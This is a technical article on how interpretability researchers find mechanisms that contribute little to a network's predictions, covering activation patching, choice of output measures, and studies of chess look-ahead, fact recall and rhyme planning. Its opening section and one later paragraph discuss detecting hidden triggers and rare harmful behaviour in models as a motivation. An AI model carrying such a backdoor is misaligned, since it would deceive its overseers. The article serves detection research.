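# Isolating mechanisms that contribute little to a model's predictions

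## What attribution measures and how a contribution can be small

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network and how they produce its behaviour. A mechanism is a computation that turns particular information into a particular effect on the output. Much of the work begins with attribution, which means scoring each part of the network by its contribution to a chosen output. Researchers then look at the parts with the highest scores. This is a sensible way to find whatever dominates a prediction, but it is poorly suited to finding a mechanism that accounts for only a few percent of the prediction or matters on one input in a thousand.

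People look for such mechanisms partly out of scientific interest. A network may get most of its ability from heuristics that involve no planning and still contain a learned search procedure that it uses on few inputs. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a procedure in a chess engine and claims it only for certain positions. People also look for these mechanisms for safety reasons. A model may have a hidden trigger, a phrase or circumstance that switches on behaviour nobody saw in testing, or it may act harmfully so rarely that no test set of ordinary size catches a case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that researchers most need internal analysis to study things that do not show in the output, such as intentions, and to verify that a capability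 is absent, since behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. The mechanism behind a trigger would presumably contribute almost nothing on ordinary inputs, so it would probably be near the bottom of a ranking by size of effect.

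### A prediction as a sum

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token itself and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that transforms the information at a single position. Heads and MLPs all take their input from the vector and add their output back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write its state after layer $\ell$ as

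$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the initial encoding and the terms in the sum are what the attention heads and the MLP of each layer added.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the summed vector by a fixed matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the logits come from a matrix multiplication, each one is also a sum, with one term for every head and every MLP. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, this makes it possible to divide a prediction among the model's components. Before the multiplication, however, the model rescales the vector (layer normalisation) by an amount that depends on everything in the vector. Researchers usually treat this scale as a constant for a fixed input,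 and then the sum holds.

The logit difference is a convenient summary of the output. It is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", for which the difference could be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". At 0, the model gives both answers the same probability, and each further unit multiplies the odds of "Rome" over "Paris" by about 2.7. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the logit difference a natural unit for transformers because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it. A component that always adds 1 gets a score of 1, whatever the rest of the model does. Training instead minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

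### Replacing a component and measuring the change

In this kind of work, a component is anything a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, a neuron or a part of the weights. Its direct effect on the output is its own term in the sum. It also has an indirect effect, because later components take what it added as input. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) calculates the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect, which has to be found by experiment.

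The simplest experiment is ablation. The researcher replaces the component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with zeros or with an average over many inputs, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. This removes everything the activation carried, relevant or not. Activation patching is more selective. It takes a clean input, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted input that differs in some chosen respect, here "The Louvre is in". The steps are:

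1. Run the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Record the logit difference again.

The patching effect is the output measure after the replacement minus the measure before it:

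$$I(c) = M(\text{clean run with } c \text{ replaced}) - M(\text{clean run})$$

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect this way for a single pair of inputs and then average it over many pairs. A component that was helping the right answer scores negative. Barez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, start from the corrupted run and measure how much a clean activation restores. With any of these conventions, patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and call for a place name, so a component that handles only those shared features will score close to zero, however much the model depends on it.

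### A share of what?

If a strong heuristic adds 4.0 to the logit difference between two answers, a second mechanism adds 0.2, and nothing else contributes, the total is 4.2. Replacing the second mechanism's output with one that favours neither answer lowers the logit difference to 4.0, a patching effect of −0.2. Replacing the heuristic's output in the same way has an effect of −4.0. The second mechanism's share of the total effect on this input is 0.2 / 4.2, or 4.8 percent.

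In this example, the two effects add up to the full 4.2. Theorists who attribute predictions to input features, rather than to internal components, call this property completeness. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define scores as complete if they sum to the prediction minus the prediction at a chosen reference. The reference in this example is the model with both outputs replaced, and a different reference could give different scores. Patching effects have no general guarantee of completeness, and even in this example the 4.8 percent would change considerably if it were calculated from a different total.

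One alternative is coverage, which Barez and colleagues define as the fraction of inputs on which the effect reaches some minimum size. If the second mechanism adds its 0.2 on every input, its coverage is 100% with a minimum of 0.1, the same as the heuristic's, but zero with a minimum of 0.5.

Another measure is the share of the reduction in loss that a mechanism accounts for. If the two answers have nearly all the probability, the loss at a logit difference of $d$ is $\ln(1 + e^{-d})$. That is 0.693 with neither mechanism and 0.015 with both, a reduction of 0.678. Removing the second mechanism from the full model raises the loss by 0.0033, which is 0.5 percent of the reduction and a tenth of the mechanism's share by logit difference. The increase is small because the heuristic alone gives the right answer a probability of 98 percent, which leaves little loss to remove. Adding the second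 mechanism to a model with neither, where its logit difference of 0.2 is the same, cuts the loss by 0.095, or 14 percent of the reduction. A mechanism's share of the loss reduction therefore depends on which other mechanisms are active when it is measured.

The totals can also distinguish mechanisms that look alike. Suppose the second mechanism adds 4.0 on 5 of every 100 inputs, where the heuristic contributes nothing, and adds nothing on the other 95, which the heuristic handles alone. Its average effect is still 0.2.

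| Second mechanism | Share of average logit difference | Inputs affected (minimum 0.5) | Share of loss reduction, by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2 on every input | 4.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Adds 4.0 on 5 inputs in 100 | 5.0% | 5% | 5.0% |

Two mechanisms can have similar average effects even though one only shifts the model's output slightly, almost never changing an answer, while the model needs the other to get certain inputs right. This difference is most of what matters to anyone worried about rare harmful behaviour, so a contribution reported as a share is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the total.

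### Five ways to get a small number

A measured effect of 0.2 can have at least five causes:

- The mechanism is weak on every input. It adds 0.2 each time.
- The mechanism is strong on few inputs. It adds 4.0 on 5 in 100 and nothing on the rest.
- A backup replaces it. The mechanism adds 2.0, but when a researcher removes it another component, idle until then, supplies 1.8.
- An opposing component offsets it. The mechanism adds 2.0, and a later component that takes in its output subtracts 1.8. Removing the mechanism takes away both.
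- Many components share the work. Ten neurons add 0.2 each, so the mechanism adds 2.0 while no single neuron scores more than 0.2.

We can call all of these weak mechanisms because the measured share is small in each case, although only the one that adds 0.2 on each input is weak in every respect. They can also occur together.

Backups and opposing components are easy to confuse because both make a contribution of 2.0 appear as 0.2 when researchers measure it. They differ in the ordinary run, before anyone intervenes. A model with a backup gets the full benefit of 2.0 and loses little when the mechanism is removed, whereas a model with an opposing component gets a net benefit of only 0.2. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads of both kinds from earlier studies. An opposing component hides the mechanism's contribution only if its output depends on the mechanism. If it subtracted 1.8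 regardless, patching the mechanism would still show a change of 2.0.

The problem would be fairly mild if a mechanism's work were shared among ten neurons that did nothing else. But Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that individual neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may extend across layers. A mechanism could then be a small part of many components, each of which mostly does something else.

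### Where weak mechanisms get lost

Noise makes small effects hard to detect in medicine or psychology, but anyone who has a trained network can repeat a forward pass (one run from input to logits) exactly. The same weights, input and arithmetic give the same logits. The randomness in chatbot replies comes afterwards, when the software draws a token from the probabilities. So a patching effect of −0.2 on one input will be −0.2 again when the measurement is repeated, and an effect a hundred times smaller is just as repeatable.

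Rounding limits how small an effect researchers can measure. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, which is coarse enough to blur an effect of 0.2 on a logit of that size. Using 32-bit arithmetic reduces the gap to about two millionths. Parallel hardware may also add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the last digits unless the researcher fixes the settings.

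Even an exact measurement gives only the effect of a particular replacement on a particular input. It does not establish that the component does anything that should be called a mechanism, and many components in a large model will have some tiny effect. Small effects are lost in the steps around the measurement, not because of their size by itself.

Thresholds are the most visible of these. A circuit is a subset of components that researchers propose as the explanation of a behaviour, and they commonly assemble it by keeping the components that clear a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 would discard all five of the cases above. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour, so a mechanism with a 4.8 percent share could fall entirely within the unexplained 20 to 40 percent.

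The choice of units can make a contribution of 2.0 look small by splitting it into ten pieces before scoring. Compensation can also hide a contribution during measurement. When a component has a backup, replacing the component activates the backup, so the measured 0.2 is the correct net effect of the replacement but not the component's original contribution.

Approximation also makes small contributions harder to measure accurately. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B, and exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each of them. Researchers therefore use attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all components at once from gradients. An error of 0.3 in such an estimate hardly matters for a component with an effect of 4.0, but it can reverse the sign if the effect is 0.2.

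Averaging over inputs is perhaps the most common way to miss an effect. Effects of +0.2 on half the inputs and −0.2 on the other half average to zero, so Kramár and colleagues take the absolute values of their gradient estimates before averaging them. This doesn't help when an effect is rare. A mechanism that adds 4.0 on one input in 1,000 has an average effect of 0.004, although patching it on that one input would show the full 4.0.

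## Choosing inputs on which the mechanism matters

Patching a rarely used mechanism on the right input shows its full effect, so the most direct way to fix a small average is to choose better inputs. Even a rough filter helps a lot. The earlier mechanism adds 4.0 to the logit difference on 5 inputs in 100. If a filter keeps 4 of those 5 and only 5 of the other 95, the average effect rises from 0.2 over all 100 inputs to 1.8 over the 9 that remain.

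Ideally, the corrupted input would change only the output of the mechanism under study. A mechanism that adds 0.2 alongside a heuristic that adds 4.0 would then account for the whole measured effect. Researchers cannot guarantee that a change to the input is this selective, but the search for look-ahead in a chess network shows how close they can get.

### Filtering chess puzzles with a weaker network

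Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through sequences of moves. Jenner and colleagues switched off the search and studied only the network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a single forward pass. Any look-ahead has to happen inside the network. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million parameters. It has one token position for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can read or patch the activations for a particular square.

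Strong players choose many moves without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where heuristics were likely to fail. They started from 900,000 puzzles on the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a record of the best line of play for both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's again. All the lines were at least three moves long. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

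1. A much smaller chess network, with 390,000 parameters, gives each of the player's moves in the best line a probability of at most 10 percent.
2. Leela gives each of those moves at least 50 percent.
3. The small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50 percent.

This left 22,500 puzzles. Most of the others dropped out because the small network could solve them. The second condition is there because the best line would be hard to find inside a network that does not play it. The third makes the opponent's reply close to forced, since the player's next move would otherwise depend on it.

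Jenner and colleagues also used the small network to choose the corrupted positions, so that each change would spoil the winning move but barely affect the small network's output. For each puzzle they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. A candidate had to reduce Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 percent while lowering the small network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between a move's probability and the combined probability of all other moves. They rejected changes that made the position clearly better for the player, since these often just create another excellent move. Of the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

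The small network stands in for Leela's heuristics. Any heuristic that the two networks share should compute nearly the same thing on the clean and the corrupted board, so patching it should have little effect. The remaining effects should come from whatever Leela has and the small network lacks. That could include look-ahead, but it presumably also includes better heuristics, since Leela has about 280 times as many parameters. Selecting inputs this way doesn't distinguish between the two, so the evidence for look-ahead has to come from where in the network the effects appear.

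### Where the effects appear

Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela stores information about a future move on the square where the piece will land. They patched the residual stream one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had changed, averaged 0.55.

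Jenner and colleagues' filters kept only corruptions that ruin the winning move, which guarantees a large total effect. But the filters do not determine which square the effect appears on, so the gap between 1.88 and 0.55 is informative.

They then patched the attention heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) stood out. An attention head computes a weight for every pair of positions, which sets how much information it moves from one to the other. With 64 squares, each head has 4,096 weights. In 29.8 percent of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that moves information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

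This result is remarkably precise, given that Leela computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position. Even the filtered puzzles vary considerably, though. The fall reached 1.5 in over 10 percent of them, but this weight had a smaller effect in the large majority.

Another experiment tested whether Leela works out the consequences of the third move. Some of its heads have attention patterns that follow how a knight, bishop or rook moves. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's destination square, but only in the heads that matched the piece making that move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles with longer lines. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. A heuristic that only marks an important square would not obviously produce this difference between pieces.

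They also trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular piece of information from a network's activations. Given the first move's destination, the probe predicted the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters. The 92 percent applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the opponent's reply is nearly forced. No probe could do as well in an open position with several reasonable replies, because there is no single third move to predict.

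### What the filtered puzzles represent

The 22,500 selected puzzles are 2.5 percent of the original 900,000, but this percentage doesn't measure how much look-ahead contributes to ordinary play. Lichess chooses puzzle positions from games because they contain a decisive tactic, so even the original set was unusual. Leela may also look ahead in positions that the small network solves, and it may solve some of the selected puzzles without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues leave open how much look-ahead contributes across all positions, and they think answering this would require a better understanding of how it combines with heuristics.

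The general relation between a filtered sample and the original one is

$$\frac{P(\text{matters} \mid \text{kept})}{P(\text{does not} \mid \text{kept})} = \frac{P(\text{matters})}{P(\text{does not})} \times \frac{P(\text{kept} \mid \text{matters})}{P(\text{kept} \mid \text{does not})}$$

where "matters" means that the mechanism has a substantial effect on the input. In the invented example of the 9 inputs, the odds rose from 5:95 to 4:5 because the filter was about 15 times as likely to keep a relevant input as an irrelevant one. To work backwards from the filtered sample, a researcher would need both rates at which the filter keeps inputs. For Leela nobody knows either.

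Once researchers have found a pathway on the filtered puzzles, they can measure its contribution to the model's predictions more directly by intervening on it in a random sample of positions from ordinary games. Setting one attention weight to zero takes one extra forward pass per position. The result would not measure the contribution of look-ahead as a whole, since other heads probably take part in it.

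The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. In many sacrifices, the player moves a piece to a square where the opponent captures it, so the first and second moves land on the same square. The first two moves did so in 47 percent of the original puzzles and 83 percent of the filtered ones. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may be especially hard for the small network. A different small network might have had different weaknesses and left a different mix.

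Most of the effects were weaker in puzzles where the first two moves landed on different squares. The L12H12 result even reversed in these puzzles, with removal of the single weight having less effect than removal of the other 4,095. An average over the whole set hides these differences because only 17 percent of the puzzles are of this kind.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, divided the puzzles more finely. Each puzzle gets a label made of digits, one for each move, and two moves have the same digit if they land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, for instance, the opponent's reply lands where the player's piece has just arrived, and the third move goes elsewhere. Cruz patched one attention head at a time in the three-move puzzles:

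| Label | Where the moves land | Heads with the strongest effects |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | Reply on the first square, third move elsewhere | L12H12, with an average fall in log odds of 0.73 |
| 111 | All three on the same square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | Reply elsewhere, third move on the reply's square | None strong |
| 123 | Three different squares | None strong |

The head that looked like the main route for look-ahead therefore matters mostly in one type of puzzle, which the filter happened to favour. For 122 and 123 puzzles, the absence of a strong head could mean that Leela does not look ahead there, or that many heads each contribute a little. Jenner and colleagues found that the third move's square still mattered when the first two moves landed on different squares, which is some evidence that many heads contribute.

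L12H12 also had larger effects when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active when it did not. Among longer puzzles, patching the fifth move's destination had a strong effect on those labelled 11223 but hardly any on those labelled 11233. Cruz proposes that L12H12 responds to a pattern in which two consecutive moves land on one square and the next lands on another, whether at the start of the line or later. If so, L12H12 is a fairly specialised part of Leela's look-ahead. Cruz acknowledges that these experiments cannot settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

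Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of around one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Such inputs are useful for studying weak mechanisms generally, because a given change in log odds changes a probability most when that probability is near one half.

### Puzzles in which another mechanism prevails

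Jenner and colleagues required Leela to play the winning move, which excluded positions where it computed the right answer and then played something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked for these positions. They used a version of the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the output the network would give if the later layers added nothing. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the winning move had the highest probability at a middle layer but not in the final output.

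They used filters similar to those of the original study, but with somewhat different thresholds, and obtained 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. A filter for correct answers would have removed all the forgotten puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. They had to change the rule for choosing corruptions because the winning move often had a low probability already. The new rule required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1.0, rather than its probability to drop below 10 percent. Log odds can reflect a large relative change in a small probability. In one puzzle, removing the weight in L12H12 reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, a fall of 1.79 in log odds, although Leela would not have played the move in either case.

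The results resembled those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's square was again unusually important, and probes found the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead operates normally in forgotten puzzles. This holds for most of them, but only 5,597 of the 8,648 were suitable for patching. A puzzle passed the test for look-ahead if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95 percent of patches to random squares, and 85.9 percent of the suitable puzzles passed.

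Another experiment tested whether the middle layers needed look-ahead to find the move. It used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Removing the single weight in L12H12 displaced the winning move from first place in 29.9 percent of the puzzles, compared with 9.8 percent when the rest of the head's weights were removed. Also removing the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure from 29.9 to 44.4 percent. Both of these figures are lower bounds on how often the layers needed look-ahead, since information about the third move can also take other routes.

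In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move was still ahead after the last layer's attention heads had run, so the final MLP accounts for much of Leela's switch to another move. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the puzzles, and in 68.3 percent Leela replaced a forcing move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. To test this explanation, they used steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations. Their vector, applied at layer 13, makes Leela place less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. With it, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

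This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the wrong answers, but weaker evidence that steering simply lets Leela use the result of a look-ahead computation it had already finished. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, steering with the same vector also led Leela to solve 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved before. Most of the vector's effect could come from making forcing moves more likely in general, which helps in puzzles because the answer is often a forcing move. The vector also made Leela fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved, while solving 519 new ones.

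The study nevertheless shows that a mechanism can be active without determining the output. This matters especially for weak mechanisms, which strong ones will usually override when the two conflict. If researchers keep only the inputs where the mechanism's answer becomes the model's output, they may discard most of the inputs on which the mechanism is active. They can avoid this by selecting inputs based on a middle layer's output or on how much the log odds change.

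### Language models: sorting prompts by how the model answers

Chess puzzles have a best line, which gives researchers something definite to look for. In language models, several mechanisms can produce the same correct word. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the author's birthplace or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) developed a method called PRISM to separate such cases and applied it to GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2.

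PRISM sorts prompts into four groups without using a weaker model:

- Generic text: sentences from Wikipedia where the next word is not a name, date or other fact.
- Guesswork: the model gives a plausible kind of answer, such as a city, but only for one wording of the question. The subjects are obscure, with few page views on Wikipedia.
- Heuristics: the model gives the same answer for at least five wordings, but the subject is an invented name, so it cannot have stored the fact. The answer must also match a detectable cue, such as the sound of the name.
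- Exact recall: the model gives the same correct answer for at least five wordings, the subject has over 1,000 page views, and no such cue is present.

An answer counts if it is among the model's three most probable next tokens. To find cues in the wording, Saynova and colleagues replaced the subject with a pronoun and ran the prompt again. If the answer was still among the model's ten most probable next tokens after "It is the capital city of", the answer did not depend on which city the original prompt had named.

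They examined each group with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject's name and then restores activations one at a time. For exact recall in GPT-2 XL, the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject stood out. Earlier researchers had interpreted these MLPs as the place where models retrieve facts. For heuristics, no position was decisive. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most.

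Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 prompts with exact recall, 340 with heuristics and 330 with guesswork. The average effect for this mixture again peaked in the middle-layer MLPs, so a researcher who saw only the average would probably conclude that the model retrieves stored facts. Yet about 67 percent of the prompts came from groups that do not support that conclusion when analysed separately. They say that exact recall may dominate the average, perhaps because the model is more confident in those answers. A concentrated effect can also remain visible after averaging reduces it to a third of its height, if the other prompts have no equally concentrated effect elsewhere.

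Much of the earlier research relied on 1,209 prompts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, and these prompts seem to involve a mixture of mechanisms. Saynova and colleagues inspected them and judged that 510 probably involved heuristics, and that 365 had subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact. They do not claim that this proves the earlier results came from such a mixture.

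All the prompts in PRISM's heuristics group have invented subjects, while its prompts for exact recall have well-known ones, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the model's unfamiliarity with the invented names. Neither group includes famous people whose birthplace the model has stored and whose name also suggests the right country. On prompts about such people, a weak heuristic might operate alongside strong recall. PRISM is therefore better for studying each mechanism alone than for finding a weak one in the presence of a strong one.

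### Language models: a task that requires a later word

Researchers can also design a task around the mechanism. Ma and Rui (2026) studied planning in *Where's the Plan?* by having models complete rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", the second has to end in a word such as "night", several tokens later. A corrupted prompt can end the first line with a different rhyme, so the contrast between the original and corrupted prompts is clear from the start.

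An initial check with probes showed that the task brought out something unusual. In ordinary text, probes could not predict the token eight places ahead better than a baseline using only word frequencies. In couplets, probes could often predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. This signal was stronger in the larger models in all three model families tested.

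Ma and Rui patched the activation at the line break, replacing it with one from a corrupted prompt, and counted how often the second line used the corrupted prompt's rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this happened in 63 percent of completions at the most effective layer (95 percent confidence interval, 48 to 78 percent). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was near zero at every layer, although probes could decode the rhyme there. Patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those two models, so they evidently get the rhyme from that word while writing the second line.

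The task thus guarantees the behaviour without guaranteeing the mechanism, because a model can complete a couplet without storing a plan at the line break. Most of the models Ma and Rui tested apparently do this. Inputs that call for planning were useful, but only a causal test could show which models used the stored information.

The patching result for Gemma-3-27B comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each pair at each layer. At the best layer, the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent. Five pairs are enough to show that the mechanism exists, but not how often the model uses it in other kinds of writing. The contrast also detects only plans about rhyme. Replacing one attention head at a time at the line break had no measurable effect, while replacing five together changed the rhyme in 46 percent of completions. Even with well-chosen inputs, testing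 components one at a time can therefore miss a mechanism spread over several of them.

### When there is no weaker model or known contrast

The Leela studies had a small network that failed on inputs Leela handled correctly. Without such a network, researchers need another way to identify inputs that heuristics cannot handle. Jenner and colleagues mention human difficulty ratings, which Lichess provides for its puzzles, but the puzzles that are difficult for people may differ from those that are difficult for a network. An earlier training checkpoint of the same model might be a closer substitute, though none of these studies used one as a filter.

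Inputs that one of the model's own middle layers gets wrong and the final layer gets right would also be natural candidates for study. When Sandmann and colleagues had Leela's layers play against one another, the output at the tenth of its 15 layers had an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of 1,055, against 2,268 for the full network. Choosing the layer is difficult because one that is too late may already include the mechanism, and the forgotten puzzles show that later outputs are not always better.

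If researchers have some idea of what information the mechanism uses, they can withhold that information and check whether the model's answer changes. The pronoun test in PRISM does this and needs no second model. If the answer stays the same, the input is a poor choice for studying the mechanism. This method will exclude some inputs where the mechanism is active but redundant, so it is better suited to a first search than to estimating how common the mechanism is.

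Choosing such inputs is harder without a known contrast. Researchers can generate many small changes to an input and keep those that alter the output, as in the chess study. But without a weaker model to screen them, most of the changes they keep will probably affect the dominant mechanisms. Ablation needs no contrast, but it removes everything a component carries, and its result depends on the replacement value. Researchers could also group inputs by which components affect the answer. Saynova and colleagues trained a small classifier on the results of causal tracing. It identified the right one of their four groups 72 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, so different mechanisms evidently leave different patterns. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, and it is unclear whether anyone could find the groups without labels.

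A stricter filter makes the effect larger but leaves fewer and less typical inputs. PRISM's exact-recall group for GPT-2 XL has 1,322 prompts covering only 191 facts. It is sensible to report how many inputs remain after each condition, analyse the main subgroups separately, and keep a random sample from before the filtering. Researchers can then use the filtered inputs to find the mechanism and the random sample to measure its share.

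These studies are little help with a hidden trigger that nobody has seen, because each began with a behaviour the researchers could already produce at will, even if they did not know how the network produced it. Without an input that activates the mechanism, researchers have no clean run to patch. They would first have to search for such an input, perhaps by looking for text that strongly activates an unexplained component.

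## Choosing the output measure and the replacement value

Even with suitable inputs, a researcher must still choose how to measure the output and what to replace a component's activation with. These choices may hardly matter for a strong mechanism. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that sees example sums whose answers are one too high and then adds one to the answers of new sums. Ablating the attention heads behind this adjustment reduced accuracy on the altered sums to 0 percent and returned accuracy on ordinary addition to 100 percent, whether the replacements were zeros, averages or activations from ordinary sums. A mechanism that contributes a few percent rarely gives such a clear result, and either choice can hide its effect or suggest one that doesn't exist.

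### How the measures treat the same change

Most studies use probability, log probability, loss, logit difference or KL divergence. On a single input, log probability and loss differ only in sign, so they detect the same things. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole output before and after the replacement:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

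where $P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ in the clean run and $Q(t)$ is its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose that replacing a component lowers the log odds of an answer by 0.5 and leaves the proportions among all other tokens unchanged. The size of the effect by the other measures depends heavily on how probable the answer was to begin with:

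| Probability before | Probability after | Fall in probability | Rise in loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.496 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.122 | 0.281 | 0.031 |
| 0.99 | 0.984 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

The log odds fall by 0.5 in every row, but the fall in probability is about 19 times smaller at a starting probability of 0.99 than at 0.50, and the rise in loss is about 43 times smaller. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that increasing a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Probability and loss are therefore poor at detecting a weak mechanism when a strong one has already made the answer nearly certain. A logit difference, like the log odds, avoids this problem, which makes it a good first choice for this kind of mechanism.

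The loss is more useful when the answer is improbable. In the first row, the loss rises by 0.496, nearly the whole change in log odds, although the probability falls by less than half a percentage point. A mechanism that supports an answer the model almost never gives, such as a harmful one, would show up in the loss on that answer but barely in its probability.

Probability also cannot fall below zero, which limits how large a negative effect can be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* gives an example from indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One attention head in GPT-2 small makes the right name less likely. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring the head's clean activation could lower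 it by at most 0.03. The measured effect was −0.022, just short of the −0.027 threshold for detection, but using logit difference as the measure did detect the head.

KL divergence covers every token, but it shrinks small effects disproportionately. When the log odds of an answer with probability $p$ change by a small amount $\delta$, the divergence is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)\delta^2$, so an effect one tenth as large gives a divergence one hundredth as large. This happens because the comparison starts from the clean run, where the divergence is at its minimum. Researchers can avoid the squaring by starting from the corrupted run and measuring how much restoring an activation reduces the divergence from the clean output, since that reduction is roughly proportional to $\delta$.

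Loss averaged over general text can be nearly the same whether you remove a mechanism that is essential to a task or one that the task doesn't need. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), zeroing four attention heads in the first layer reduced a model's accuracy on one task from 84.3 to 15.1 percent, but raised the validation loss only from 1.706 to 1.823. Zeroing four other heads in the same layer raised the loss almost as much, to 1.802, but left task accuracy at 84.7 percent.

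### Effects outside the measure

Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer does. If a mechanism adds 0.2 to a logit difference and a heuristic adds 4.0, removing the mechanism never changes the answer, so accuracy stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn of the opposite mistake, where many components contribute but a measure based on the top answer may attribute the whole effect to whichever one pushes the model over the threshold.

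A logit difference misses changes to tokens outside the chosen pair. Suppose a mechanism adds 3.0 to the logit of "Naples" after "The Colosseum is in", which raises the probability of "Naples" from 0.1 to 2.0 percent. Replacing the mechanism leaves the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.04, slightly more than in the middle row of the table. A researcher who does not know which tokens to watch could therefore start with KL divergence, see which tokens changed most, and then measure their log odds, where this effect is the full 3.0. However, KL divergence also includes every change unrelated to the mechanism.

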